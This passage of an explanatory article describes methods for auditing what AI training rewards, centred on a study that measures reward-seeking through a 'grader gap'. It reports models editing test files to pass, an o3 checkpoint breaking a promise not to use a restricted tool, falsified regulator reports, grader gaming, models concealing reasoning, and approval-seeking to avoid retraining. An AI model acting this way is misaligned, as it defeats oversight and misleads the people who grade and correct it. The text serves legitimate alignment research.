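| Controlled editing | Ability to score new texts | Rewriting twice gave effects near zero for attributes that should have none (Reber and colleagues) | Includes side effects that always come with the attribute |
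| Criteria proposed by a language model | Scored or ranked outputs; new scores to test proposals | Proposed injected attributes (Wang and colleagues); largely recovered three known rules (*Inverse Constitutional AI*) | Misses attributes that are very rare or nearly universal in the samples |
| Inspection of internals | Weights | Ranked the right feature first in six of six runs (*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*) | Autoencoders added little on *AuditBench* and *Pando* |
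| Inverse reinforcement learning | Models from before and after training | Closely approximated five known reward models (Beigi and colleagues) | Cannot separate rewards that lead to the same behaviour |
| Searching the training data | Training data | Led three teams to the invented biases (Marks and colleagues) | Much weaker if no document describes the criterion |
| Sampling from the trained model in unusual formats | Control over the input format | Found the planted behaviour in up to 58% of runs (*AuditBench*) | Little or no gain on the hardest example-trained models |

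## Has the model learned the rewarded features or learned to please the grader?

An auditor who finds every criterion a pipeline rewards may still be unable to predict what the trained model will do once the grader changes.

Two models trained with a judge that favours length may both give long science answers, but for different reasons. The first has acquired a habit of writing at length, while the second writes whatever it predicts its grader will reward, and it correctly predicts that this grader rewards length. As long as the grader does so, the two models can produce the same answers, and the auditor will infer the same rewarded features from both. If the developer then announces a new judge that penalises padding, and both models see the announcement, the second will shorten its answers straight away, while the first will keep padding until further training removes the habit.

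In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call the second model's tendency reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic test in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in the scoring. A model might learn to skip difficult software tests without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

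The difference affects how much we can trust a list of rewarded features. A reward-seeker may drop a listed habit when it thinks nobody is grading, or take up a new one it has only read about, as the model in Anthropic's auditing game did. Reward-seeking may also be hard to train away, because when developers penalise a bad behaviour, a reward-seeker may learn only that graders now penalise it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

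To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They use Python coding style, because either style works equally well. For example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
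2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents cover only what the grader or the users prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model under test has no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets of documents. They fine-tune a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that prefers for-loops and users who prefer comprehensions.
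4. Both copies receive the same coding tasks, whose prompts mention neither preference.
5. The researchers compare how often the two copies write comprehensions.

Write R for the share of solutions that use comprehensions. The grader gap is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

The table shows the gap for three invented models:

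| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Leans towards users | 35% | 65% | −30 points |
| Has a fixed habit | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A gap of zero can also mean that the grader and users influence the model equally. Comparing each of them with a third authority helps to distinguish this from a fixed habit. A model that follows both favours each of them over an authority it ignores, whereas a model with a fixed habit shows no gap in any pairing. Højmark and colleagues used two further authorities: OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union regulation that they expected to have little influence.

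Percentage points can understate a change when one style is already almost universal, so most of the comparisons use log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of R. The first model's rates of 70% and 40% give a log-odds gap of 1.25. Rates of 98% and 90% differ by only eight points but give a larger gap of 1.69.

### Why one belief is not enough

A simpler test would instil a belief about the grader alone. If a model writes more comprehensions after learning that its grader prefers them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may have inferred that users want them too, or the documents may have made comprehensions more likely just by mentioning them.

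The team had this problem in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about the European regulation, which required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so it could not show which one the model was trying to please. The team now gives the rival authority the opposite preference, which blocks the inference about compliance, and trains both copies on documents about both styles.

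Stating the two preferences in the prompt would take much less effort than fine-tuning, but a model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. When Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt-only version on an early and a late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the gap didn't grow with training and often shrank. With fine-tuning on documents, the gap grew with training.

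The researchers trust the document version more than the prompt version, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow. A sceptic could object that they chose the method that confirmed their expectation, but two other findings support the choice. The late checkpoint was less responsive to prompt instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt version. The document version has also passed tests on models whose aims the researchers knew in advance.

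### Tests on models with known aims

For the first of these tests, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, for example, the grader's lead over users was 81 points.

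On the other three sets of coding tasks, the method still identified the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its aim least thoroughly. Their explanation is plausible, but an auditor who did not know the version's training aim would have reached the wrong conclusion from the gap alone. The gap did move towards users after training, so it is safer to compare a model before and after training than to rely on a single gap.

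The second test used models that somebody else had trained. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap over the three rival authorities changed as follows:

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
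| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5, which fits the figures. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than one trick. The table covers only the choice between comprehensions and for-loops. Gaps averaged over three style choices generally grew on the other tasks too, but the results for Kimi K2.5 were unclear on one set.

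### A growing gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. With six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the last. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the gap between grader and users probably shrank on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

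Part of the growth may come from the model recalling the documents more often. The last checkpoint's reasoning included their contents more often than the first's, and what it included was almost always the grader's preference. In many runs, then, the model may not have weighed the grader's preference against users' preferences, because it recalled only the grader's. When the researchers kept only the solutions whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew. But this check is weak, because the filter removed about 99% or more of the first checkpoint's solutions on each of the ten sets of tasks added for this experiment.

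The team also replaced coding style with a choice that matters for safety. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

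| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already expected this. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, and a developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model was honest. The difference between the checkpoints was similar in a second scenario, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying reports to a regulator.

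### Side effects of the documents

Fine-tuning on documents changes the model the auditor is trying to study. In a separate set of conflicts between authorities, the three models trained to please a known authority sided with their own authority 67% to 72% of the time before the fine-tuning and 37% to 46% afterwards. They still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others, so the fine-tuning weakened the tendency but did not hide it. Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for other side effects on unrelated prompts.

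The fine-tuning may also fail to instil the belief deeply enough. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a related attempt with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. Training on these documents did not protect a Llama model from the wider misalignment that learning to reward-hack can cause. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results. If an auditor finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked.

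More capable models might also recognise an implanted belief as false and hide their usual behaviour. The team used language models to search about 80,000 samples for signs of this, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one in which a model wondered whether its information about the grader was a red herring. The search could detect only doubts that the models had written down.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model and covers three coding-style choices and one choice between honesty and finishing the task. Most of the tasks were short, so it is unclear how the results apply to agents that work for days.

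### Approval as an end or a means

A large gap does not show why a model wants approval. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to protect a different goal, for example because a low score could lead developers to retrain it. Both kinds of model follow the grader while it has power over them, so the test can't distinguish them. They could behave differently once that power ends, because the second kind would no longer have a reason to please the grader.

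An auditor could also try to convince the model that the grader still scores its work but that nobody will use the scores to change or replace the model. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should keep following the grader, while one that seeks approval as a means to something else should follow it less. This would work only if the model believed the documents, and a model trying to avoid being changed or replaced might have good reason to doubt them.

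### What developers report about their own models

Developers have also found their models reasoning about graders without any special fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues describe a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. It also received a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases from early in training in which the model reasoned about a grader although nothing in the prompt mentioned grading. In one case, it was asked to schedule a social media post and listed what "the grader probably checks". In another, a user asked it to publish a lesson on a date that had already passed, and instead of asking the user what to do, it speculated that the grader's clock might be wrong. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such reasoning in the finished model, which also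 showed less concerning behaviour overall than its predecessors.

A model's written reasoning may not show that it is thinking about a grader. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. It judged that the model was trying to game the grader in 0.5% of episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, and suspects that 5% may be too low because it examined only 50 points in each episode.

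A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so grader awareness alone doesn't establish reward-seeking. Interventions provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. Suppressing this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppression also lowered the reward the model earned in training, which suggests that thinking about the grader had helped it score well.

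Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines an evaluation. OpenAI measures metagaming from the model's written reasoning, but it found that GPT-6 Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning. The grader gap is one such technique, because it compares what the two copies do.
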